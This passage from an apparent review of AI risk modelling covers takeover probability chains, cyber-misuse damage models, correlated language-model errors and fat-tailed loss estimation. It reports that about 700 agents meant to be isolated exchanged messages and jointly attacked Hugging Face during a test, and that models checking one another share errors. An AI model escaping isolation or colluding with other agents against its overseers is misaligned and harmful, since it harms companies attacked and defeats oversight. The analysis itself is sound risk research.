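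Using few premises, or none, carries the opposite risk. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover directly may picture one vivid story without noticing how many separate things have to go wrong in it. Some events require many conditions, which are easy to miss in a short argument.

A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's 5% excludes others, such as developers building dangerous systems out of curiosity when nobody has a strong incentive to, so he thought he should add a percentage point or two. If his six probabilities are right, 5% is therefore a lower bound. How much another route adds depends on how likely the two are to occur together. Two routes with a 5% chance each give a combined chance of 10% if they never coincide, 9.75% if they are independent, and 5% if they always coincide.

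Carlsmith had two further doubts, and both suggest that his estimate was too high. His argument describes a very specific future, and he suspected that such visions usually turn out wrong. He also discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it, and he found it hard to correct for their influence.

### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks

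Jackson and colleagues call the first of the two recent approaches scenario-based estimation. The modeller picks representative scenarios, breaks each into measurable factors and estimates how AI changes every factor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated:

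Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline without useful AI. Their published example is ransomware against small companies, in which ten-person criminal groups steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. They started with about 80 candidate groups and kept the 40% thought to use both theft and encryption. Of those, they kept the 29% thought to break in through software flaws, which left about 10 groups.

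Some of the evidence is weak, including the evidence for the 40%. One source reported data theft in 30% of attacks involving encryption and another in 96% of ransomware cases, but these sources measure different things. Murray and colleagues chose 40% because it was the most directly usable figure. With 90% instead, the number of groups would be about 21.

For the number of attempts, they made three calculations:

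- A team of ten could probably manage about 150 attacks a year.
- Records suggest 3 to 4 successful attacks per person per year. With a 10% chance of success, a team would need about 350 attempts.
- A team might want 12 ransoms a year to stay motivated. If 10% of attacks succeed and 30% of those victims pay, that takes 400 attempts.

They gave more weight to the first and settled on 200 attempts per group a year. At a 10% success rate, ten groups carry out 200 successful attacks a year.

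Two of those calculations contain a hidden dependency, because they use the 10% success rate to work out the number of attempts. If the true success rate is 20%, the second calculation gives 175 attempts instead of 350, so the two errors cancel and the number of successful attacks stays the same. A program that varies attempts and success rates separately will make the number of successes look more uncertain than it is, given the records.

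#### From a test score to a higher risk

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and these nine covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the full set of nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

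An attack needs several steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data. Each expert estimated the chance that a step succeeds, given the AI system's test score and success at the previous step. Conditioning on the score removes one cause of success that the steps share, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Other shared causes remain, such as how well the victim protects its network.

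Conditioning on only the previous step is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise it can leave out some of the dependence between steps. In the six-step example, it gives 50% for the first step and 82% for each of the others, which multiply to 18.5%. This is much closer than 1.6% to the correct 26.6%, but still too low.

Other simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. Murray and colleagues count an attack as a success only if every included step succeeds. This makes success look too rare, because criminals who fail to steal any data but do encrypt the files may still get paid. The model also assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves, so it predicts too much damage if companies respond by protecting themselves better.

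### Carrying the experts' uncertainty into the result

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would produce a single number with no indication of its reliability. Murray and colleagues instead asked each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the truth lay in between. They then used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

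1. Fit a curve to each expert's answers, showing how likely that expert considers each possible value.
2. Pick one expert at random.
3. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves.
4. Multiply the values and record the result.
5. Repeat with another randomly chosen expert until the results form a stable distribution.

Using one expert at a time matters for the same reason as in the six-step example. If one expert gives 0.9 for every step and another gives 0.1, averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 1.6%, while multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives 26.6%. The method preserves the dependence that comes from differences between experts, but it does not automatically preserve dependence within one expert's answers, such as a belief that if attackers turn out to be more numerous than expected, they will also be more active.

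In the ransomware baseline, the plausible number of attackers ranges from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts from 75 to 500. If these vary independently and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the top of the 90% range for their product is about 63 times the bottom. If they always rise and fall together, the top is 267 times the bottom. Leaving out that dependence would make a very uncertain estimate look much more precise than it is.

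#### Human and simulated experts

The language model's estimates of probabilities in the ransomware scenario were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the language model's.

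The human experts also gave wider ranges than the language model. They left more room for extreme outcomes, and increasingly so for more capable AI. The language model sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable system, which contradicts its instructions. One human expert made a similar mistake, giving a factor a value with AI that was a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

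Narrowing a range can lower the average even when the most likely value stays the same. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a curve whose average is one sixth of the lowest value, plus four sixths of the most likely value, plus one sixth of the highest. If the most likely number of attempts is 200, limits of 50 and 1,000 give an average of 308, while limits of 150 and 250 give 200. This effect helps explain why estimated risk fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers gained access to the best AI of October 2025. The language model's output also included the argument that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

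Estimated risk rose in the other seven scenarios, and it rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed that AI could solve every task in both test sets. They do not consider the results a forecast and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can say which ones they disagree with.

### Bayesian networks

The second approach starts from a threshold, such as a level of risk at which a company should stop releasing a system, and estimates the probability that it has been crossed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. For example, the quality of malicious software that an AI system can write might affect the chance of a successful attack.

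Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the six-step example, the network would have one node for the world and an arrow from it to each step. The table for each step would give 90% in the first world and 10% in the second. The program calculates the combined probability correctly, so nobody has to imagine what the earlier steps imply.

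New evidence about one step changes the probabilities across the network. If the first step happens, the probability of the dangerous world rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. If the first step fails, the probability of the second drops to 18%. A modeller can add new test results or reported attacks in the same way to see how they change the chance of crossing the threshold.

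The numbers come from past incidents, research, tests and expert opinion. Where data are scarce, the modeller can treat an expert's estimate as a small set of observations, with more observations for a more confident expert. If an expert's estimate of 30% counts as ten observations, it contributes three successes and seven failures. If ten real tests then produce eight successes, the combined estimate is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

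Murray and colleagues also drew their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two approaches use overlapping mathematics. The main difference is that a scenario follows one kind of attack from start to finish, while the threshold network is meant to show how capabilities, defences and other conditions together determine the risk. Murray and colleagues' networks estimate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but they contain too few links to show, for example, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

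#### The price of including dependence

A network represents only the links its author draws. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

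One reason is the amount of work involved, since five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45. Probability tables grow even faster. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 8 probabilities, but one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to guess most of them, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these extra numbers can cancel out their benefit.

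Standard networks also can't contain loops. For example, an attack may lead companies to improve their defences, attackers may then change their methods, and companies may improve their defences again. A modeller can represent this loop by copying the network for each month or year, but every copy adds numbers to estimate. Someone also has to keep revising the network's structure as attackers and AI systems change, or its assumptions will become outdated.

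Neither approach has been checked against real outcomes, which is the most important test. The AI catastrophes they model haven't happened, and records of even ordinary cyberattacks are poor because attackers seldom publish their failures and companies often don't disclose break-ins. Modellers can check whether a result is stable when they change the inputs, but a stable result may still be wrong. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current models give lower bounds on risk, because no set of scenarios covers everything. Jackson and colleagues add that leaving out interactions between the factors can make an estimate too low or too high.

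### Different language models, the same mistakes

Risk models increasingly have to include dependence between AI systems too. A company might use one language model to check another's work and assume it will catch most mistakes. As with the two safeguards that share a cause of failure, the benefit depends on how often both models fail on the same work.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in pairs on multiple-choice questions. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

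| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but using different companies' models did not eliminate shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers. Replacing two models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike.

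Bradley (2024) found in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that wrong answers were systematically correlated across language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports higher agreement on legal questions, where the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The Colombian study also had 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model, which was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy, and shared errors prevent the other models from making up for them.

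Models agree on wrong answers partly because some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which will attract many models, and perhaps many people, even if nothing connects them. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone who relies on a second model to catch errors, because both models still fail on the same question. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepts mistakes that it would have made too.

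These percentages are a good reason to doubt that models fail independently, but they can't go straight into a risk model. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a modeller needs to know how often the second fails when the first does. The models were also answering exam-style questions rather than trying to spot a dangerous action.

They are also relevant to Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts. All five were the same language model with different instructions, and their estimates varied less than the human experts' did. Some of that agreement may be genuine, but five versions of one model probably share many errors, so they should count as far fewer than five independent opinions.

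### Agents in a shared test

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can be linked more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would be expected to join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. Dependence can also arise when one contractor runs tests for several laboratories, because a single mistake in its set-up could affect all their results.

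The number of agents in a risk model is a poor guide to the number of independent chances for something to go wrong, or for something to stop it. With 1,200 independent agents and an average participation of 58%, nearly every test would have between 650 and 750 participants. If the agents communicate, the same average could come from many tests in which almost none join and many in which almost all do. A modeller interested in large coordinated failures therefore needs to know how participation varies from test to test, as well as its average.

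The incident does not give a probability of catastrophe. The 700 agents acted together, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many comparable tests took place without an attack and how similar their conditions were to ordinary use. Even a reliable rate would cover only an early part of a chain such as Carlsmith's. The incident provides very little evidence about whether a break-in at one company would lead to harm above his trillion-dollar threshold and then to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or about how people might respond along the way.

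## Models of how large AI losses can be

A chain of steps like Carlsmith's estimates the probability of a catastrophe, but insurers and governments that set money aside for losses also need to know how large those losses could be. Loss models combine estimates of the number of harmful events and the size of each.

### How insurers model losses

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a simple version called the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the size of each is an independent draw from the same distribution. A modeller can simulate it in four steps:

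1. Draw the number of events in a year. At an average of two a year, about 14% of years have none and 5% have five or more.
2. Draw a size for each event.
3. Add the sizes to get the year's total loss.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then calculate the average total or the value at risk.

The average yearly loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average size. If sizes have a thin tail, an insurer can estimate that average from a modest record and make its results steadier by selling more policies. With 100 times as many independent customers, the random variation per customer falls to a tenth. If sizes have a fat tail, an estimate from a modest record is less reliable, and selling more policies steadies the results less.

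### The tail index

The tail index, α, is the exponent of a power law, and a lower index means a fatter tail. The Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, has a smallest loss m and gives the chance that a loss exceeds x:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The average loss is m × α / (α − 1) when α is above 1. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, so the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as more losses are added instead of settling. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or below.

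The table uses a smallest loss of $1 million.

| Tail index | Average loss | Size that 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds | Share of the average from those losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11 million | $534 million | 53% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $100 million | 10% |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $10 million | 1% |

With an index of 1.1, half of all losses are below $1.9 million, but the largest 1 in 1,000 average $5.9 billion. A record of 100 incidents has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none of these very large losses. The expected average of a record without any is $5.1 million, less than half the true average. If one occurs, it adds at least $5.3 million to the average of the 100.

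Raising the index from 1.1 to 1.5 cuts the average loss by almost three-quarters but lowers the median only from $1.9 million to $1.6 million, so the difference would be hard to notice from typical incidents.

A modeller can estimate the tail index from the whole record instead of averaging the losses, but the estimate is still imprecise. With 100 exactly measured Pareto losses and an estimate of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 1.32. An index of 1.32 implies an average loss of $4.1 million, while any index of 1 or less implies an infinite average. The true average must be finite because no real loss can exceed the world's wealth, but an index of 0.9 still gives an average of $54 million when losses are capped at $100 trillion.

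Insurers can avoid much of this problem by capping what they pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. With a $20 million limit, the insurer in the example pays an average of $3.6 million per loss if the index is 1.1 and $2.6 million if it is 1.5, so it can set a reasonable price without knowing much about the tail. But at an index of 1.1, customers or the public have to bear the part above the limit, which is about two-thirds of the average loss.

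Without limits, selling more policies helps much less. At a tail index of 1.1, having 100 times as many independent customers reduces the variation per customer by only about a third. Trout and colleagues warn that diversification fails entirely if the tail is heavy enough. For independent Pareto losses, that happens at an index of 1 or below.

### Fitting only the largest losses

Small losses are often a poor guide to large ones, so extreme-value methods fit a curve only to losses above a high threshold. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a loss already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y:

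(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape ξ controls the tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ, so an index of 1.1 corresponds to a ξ of about 0.91. When ξ is zero, the curve is exponential and has a thin tail. When ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

Suppose the threshold is $10 million and β is $9.1 million. About 8% of the losses above the threshold exceed $100 million if ξ is 0.91, but only about 1 in 20,000 do if ξ is zero.

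The method has a sound mathematical basis, because for a wide range of distributions the losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve. The difficulty is that a high threshold leaves few losses to fit. If a modeller keeps the ten largest of 100 losses and estimates ξ at 0.91, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 2.1. That range includes both a tail with a fixed maximum and one with an infinite average. (The formula is itself only approximate with so few losses.)

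### Borrowing a distribution from a similar technology

While AI has almost no loss record, a modeller can start with a technology that has one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests taking a loss distribution from ordinary automation and adding a small chance of an extreme failure, whose losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as the generalised Pareto. Experts choose the probability of such a failure and the shape of the tail until there are enough AI data to estimate them.

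He tests the idea on an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. AI improves each stage on average but adds a small chance of an unusual failure. He links the stages in two ways, with a Gaussian copula and with a Markov chain in which each stage can move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The results below are in arbitrary units of cost or time, and the two methods use different scales.

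| Use of AI | Average, copula | Worst 5%, copula | Average, Markov chain | Worst 5%, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 129.8 |
| Some stages | 10.9 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 165.6 |
| All stages | 11.8 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 210.8 |

The "worst 5%" columns give the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as the expected shortfall. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the overall average but makes the tail heavier. But in the Markov version, AI raises the overall average, and in the copula version, using AI for some stages improves the worst outcomes.

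These simulations use invented inputs, so they can't show whether real AI systems have heavier tails. The forecasting errors meant to be extreme also average only 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so most of the "extreme" errors are smaller than a typical ordinary one.

The expert's choice of tail can determine whether AI looks worthwhile. In the warehouse, picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI and 8 with it, apart from a 2% chance of an extreme failure. Suppose the time taken when such a failure occurs follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 50 units. The overall average with AI is then 9.3 units if the tail index is 3, 10.8 if it is 1.5 and 18.8 if it is 1.1. AI saves time on average only in the first case.

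Perrier recommends re-estimating the inputs as real data come in. But at a failure rate of 2%, a company needs about 5,000 runs to observe 100 failures, and by then it may have replaced the AI system. The choice of technology to borrow inputs from also matters. Standard & Poor's used much the same method when it adapted default rates from corporate debt to mortgage securities, with very bad results.

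### Random movement near a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes an explanation for why AI losses might have a fat tail. In the model, a control parameter, such as the computing power used for training or the intensity of attacks on the system, moves randomly around a critical value. Below that value nothing bad happens, but above it the system jumps to a harmful state. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss then depends mainly on the chance of crossing the threshold, and that losses can have a Pareto-like tail.

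Whether a threshold produces fat-tailed losses depends on how the loss changes beyond it. In his proof, Perrier assumes that the system's state grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. If the loss is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold, halving the distance doubles the loss. Very close to the threshold, the parameter is half as likely to land within half the distance, so losses at least twice as large are half as common. That gives a tail index of 1, even if the parameter follows a bell curve.

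His worked example, a fold (a standard case in the mathematics of sudden change), behaves differently. The state is zero at the critical value and grows with the square root of the parameter's distance from it. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to that distance. A parameter that follows a bell curve then produces losses with a tail as thin as the bell curve's. The losses have a fat tail only if the parameter does, a condition the paper mentions only briefly.

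The model therefore replaces an assumption about losses with one about the parameter or the way the system fails. It uses no data or simulation, and Perrier does not specify what the parameter would be in a real AI system. If engineers could identify it, keeping it well below the critical value would reduce the risk whatever the shape of the tail.

### Imagined disasters with real underwriters

A loss model based on past events gives no weight to disasters that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process to fill this gap:

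1. An agency writes a detailed story of a possible AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these estimates with those for events that have already occurred and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes another story, and the process repeats.

The US Treasury already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people. However, the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so its exercise is a precedent for only half of what the underwriters would have to do.

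The mathematics compares this process with relying on observed events alone. Suppose underwriters think an imagined disaster would happen once in 50 years and cost $10 billion, an average of $200 million a year. An analyst who would have noticed only a quarter of that risk without the exercise would underestimate the yearly loss by $150 million. This conclusion holds only if the underwriters are right on average, which the main model assumes.

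Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the writers from the underwriters helps guard against overly alarmist estimates, because the underwriters can treat a frightening story with scepticism. But they acknowledge that nothing can correct an estimate of an event that never occurs.

Some evidence suggests that underwriters can judge rare events well. Trout and colleagues report that early nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. But the insurers had engineers who could inspect the plants, and the comparison tests estimates of how often accidents happen, not of how much they cost.

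The process is also a weak way to estimate the tail index, because the writers choose the size of each disaster. If they write ten stories about $10 billion losses and one about a $1 trillion loss, that mix reflects their interests as well as how likely such losses are. The formulas used to calculate the exercise's benefit also include the variance of loss sizes, which is infinite for a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or less.

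*Dark Speculation* contains no data or simulation. Its basic model leaves out both clusters of attacks and failures that spread from one industry to another, though the paper suggests that later versions could include them. The paper adds that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from its developers', might favour harmful actions that nobody has imagined.

### Signs that losses per incident are rising

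Trout and colleagues use real cases instead of a fitted distribution to show how large AI losses can be. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, saying they had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026 a growing number of families were suing AI companies over deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect each case could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

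These cases show that AI can now be involved in much more serious harm than a wrong refund. They are weaker evidence about the distribution of losses, because they are hand-picked and the comparison is between a small court award and alleged losses and possible settlements.

The largest loss also tends to rise when there are more incidents, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. An incident index that Trout and colleagues cite roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss of the year 2.5 times as large at a tail index of 1.5, and 3.5 times as large at 1.1. The increase in their examples is far bigger, but a fair test would need the size of every loss in each year.

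Trout and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single fault could cause losses at many businesses at once. Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. If a fault at one of them costs 10,000 businesses $100,000 each, the total is $1 billion, even though no single business has lost very much. Backup models from other companies and fast repairs reduce this risk, so they write only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Several of them, including the lead author, work for companies that sell or arrange insurance.

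### What AI incident databases leave out

The same report found that the ratio of AI incidents to usage fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because usage grew much faster than incidents. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 recalculations that left out one or two data series. But the index has only three yearly points, and the ratio doesn't measure how costly the worst incidents are.

The sources behind the index were not designed for pricing losses. The AI Incident Database relies on press reports and volunteers, so its coverage depends partly on how newsworthy AI failures are. Businesses have reason to hide their failures. AI agents can also fail unnoticed, because they may keep running while producing plausible but wrong results. Court records miss private settlements, and a lawsuit may take years to produce a figure for the loss.

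Figures from AI companies include banned accounts and removed content, so they count harm that the companies prevented as well as harm that occurred. They also rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse.

Missing incidents can distort the estimated tail index in either direction. Suppose the true index is 1.5, and each tenfold increase in the size of a loss doubles the chance that someone reports it. The reported losses will then have an index of about 1.2. If the smallest loss is $1 million, that raises the estimated average from $3 million to $6 million. If companies instead hide their largest losses by settling privately, the tail will look too thin. Adding more incidents won't correct either error if reporting habits stay the same.

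### The dispute over single-number forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2022), in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*, argue that it is a mistake to forecast a fat-tailed variable, such as the death toll of a pandemic, with a single number. Past averages are unreliable because the true average depends heavily on extreme events that may not have happened yet. A good track record also gives little assurance, because one huge error can outweigh years of accurate forecasts. They advise decision-makers to study the tail and take precautions against ruin instead of waiting for a better forecast.

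Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2022) took the other side in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They agreed that many pandemic forecasts had been poor, but thought modellers could fix some of the problems by forecasting whole distributions and checking them against results. They also wanted modellers to consider extreme outcomes for every kind of harm, including harm from the precautions.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended forecasting tournaments in *False dichotomy alert*. Tetlock, who helped organise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had developed the idea of superforecasters in earlier contests. He and his colleagues replied that those contests were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgement on questions that resolve quickly, not to measure the tails of distributions. They also asked how anyone could justify expensive precautions against a rare disaster without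 at least an implicit estimate of its probability. But they conceded that it was unclear how much their methods could improve such estimates.

Taleb and a different group of co-authors replied in *The probability conflation* (2023) that estimating the probability of an extreme event is different from estimating its expected cost. Suppose two forecasters correctly estimate that 1 AI incident in 1,000 will cost more than $500 million, but one assumes a tail index of 1.1 and the other assumes 1.5. Incidents above that threshold would cost $5.5 billion on average under the first assumption and $1.5 billion under the second. A tournament that scores only whether losses pass $500 million would give both forecasters the same score.

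This is a serious objection to using a single average for AI losses. It is a weaker objection to using a median date for AGI, because every distribution has a median, and the median doesn't depend on how late the latest dates are. Tetlock and his colleagues are also right that choosing precautions requires some judgement about probability. Almost any activity could be part of some imaginable catastrophe, so the possibility of ruin alone isn't enough to decide which precautions are worth taking.

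### Has anyone shown that AI losses are fat-tailed?

So far, fat tails in AI losses are an assumption. To demonstrate them, researchers would need a reasonably complete record of large losses, with an amount for each. The record for epidemics is closer to this. *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied extreme-value methods to the estimated death tolls of 72 outbreaks over about 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail, though the historical figures are uncertain.

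Assuming a fat tail is still reasonable, because AI systems share suppliers and software, so one fault can affect many users at once. The existing data also could not rule out a fat tail. Even if the tail index were as low as 1.1, a sample of 100 incidents would usually include none of the largest 1 in 1,000 losses.

An insurer that expects 20 losses a year, each of at least $1 million, would have to plan for an average yearly cost of $60 million if the tail index is 1.5 and $220 million if it is 1.1. The insurer can't reliably tell from the public record which index to use.

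## Safeguards proposed for AI forecasts

Many safeguards for AI forecasts limit the damage from an error or expose it sooner without removing its cause. Similarly, an insurer that cannot estimate the tail of its losses can still cap what it pays on each claim.

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations in their RAND report. Three are for planners, who should treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess a plan, and ask how each forecast would change under different policies. The other five would improve the forecasts through more varied methods, independent checks of influential models, independent tests of AI systems, faster monitoring, and better records inside AI companies of how much research AI does.

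GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND report. Human reviewers found outdated facts, overconfident claims and references to papers that do not exist, and they checked every citation before publication. They saw no sign that the errors favoured a particular conclusion. But language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using three of them is a weaker check than it would be if their errors were independent.

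### More measurements from more sources

If a developer trains a system on a public test, even by accident, a high score is weak evidence of how well the system handles new problems. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 had to guess missing answer options from the MMLU benchmark. It guessed correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. A held-out test avoids this problem because the testing organisation keeps the questions secret. Testers can also use questions written after the system's training. For example, the programming test LiveCodeBench uses recent competition problems.

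A test's secrecy depends on who has access to it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and could see most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. A secret test can also become too easy. Sarma and colleagues gave FrontierMath as an example of a test built to last, but in September 2026 QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, which runs it, had declared its hardest tier saturated.

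Organisations must keep replacing their tests, and each replacement can break the series of scores that forecasters rely on. Anchor tasks, which appear in both the old and new versions of a test, help to connect the two. If a group of systems passes 60% of the anchor tasks and 40% of the new ones, a modeller can estimate how much harder the new tasks are, then convert a later system's score to the old scale. Genewein and colleagues recommend benchmark stitching, which extends this idea to many tests by comparing systems scored on more than one of them.

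Anchor tasks are older, so developers are more likely to have trained on them. If that raises the pass rate on the anchor tasks from 60% to 80%, the modeller will overestimate the difficulty of the new tasks and overrate later systems. Errors can also compound across versions. If each new version inflates growth by 10%, five replacements inflate it by 61%.

A second organisation that tested AI models on its own tasks, and timed people on those tasks itself, could reveal errors that re-analysing METR's data cannot. METR's stress tests varied the analysis but kept the same tasks. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to fund several such organisations outside the leading AI companies. They cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report for the same models, partly because developers use unusual prompts. A second organisation would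 help less if it borrowed METR's tasks, or if developers gave both organisations access to the same few systems.

Forecasters also need more outcomes to check their predictions against. The RAND report proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. A tournament run for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015 showed that careful scoring can identify people who forecast much better than simple baselines. But nobody knows how to apply those weights to questions about the distant future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

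### Dated assumptions and triggers for revision

Jackson and colleagues recommend that modellers keep a log of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Adding a date and a reason to revise makes stale entries easier to find. An entry for Biological Anchors might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Better algorithms halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years |
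| Date | 2020 |
| Main evidence | One paper on six image-recognition models |
| Confidence | Low |
| Revise if | Measurements on language models show faster progress |

A log of assumptions takes little effort to keep, but it contains only those the modeller has noticed, and someone has to check it. Cotra openly described the weak evidence for her efficiency forecast, yet people kept using her dates. Jackson and colleagues note that monitoring depends on who can see the relevant data and who has the authority and money to act on it.

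#### When to revise

Participants in their workshop generally preferred revisions prompted by new evidence over a fixed schedule alone. A fixed schedule can be too slow, as with the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in January 2025 and was supposed to be annual but needed two updates that autumn because AI had advanced too quickly. Revising after every major model release, however, could be too frequent. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, which would have required four revisions in that time.

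A numerical trigger for revising a forecast involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. Suppose a modeller expects time horizons to double every 196 days and will revise the forecast when a new measurement exceeds it by a certain factor. Measurements fall within a factor of four of the true horizon 95% of the time, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows how long the true horizon, if it began doubling every 89 days, would take to exceed the forecast by that factor.

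| Revise when a measurement exceeds the forecast by | False alarms, if the forecast is right | Delay, if growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16% of measurements | 5 months |
| 4 times | 2.5% | 11 months |
| 8 times | 0.2% | 16 months |

Under the middle rule, the horizon would have grown almost 13-fold by the time it reached four times the forecast. Averaging several systems would allow a tighter trigger only if their measurement errors were not all in the same direction.

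Triggers also have to be measurable. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or have substantially automated more than half of AI research. METR's early 2026 test set could not have detected the ability to complete such long projects, because its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. The closest published figure for research automation is Anthropic's rating of how much of its own research Claude leads, which covers only one company.

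Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without much change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what those results meant. A trigger can at least force a review, even if it can't determine what to do next.

#### Scheduled backtests and partial checks

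Regular backtests can reveal an outdated assumption that nobody has thought to question. The RAND report calls for modellers to compare predictions with outcomes systematically. Even one backward run can be useful, as when titotal used one to find the faulty multiplier in the AI 2027 simulation.

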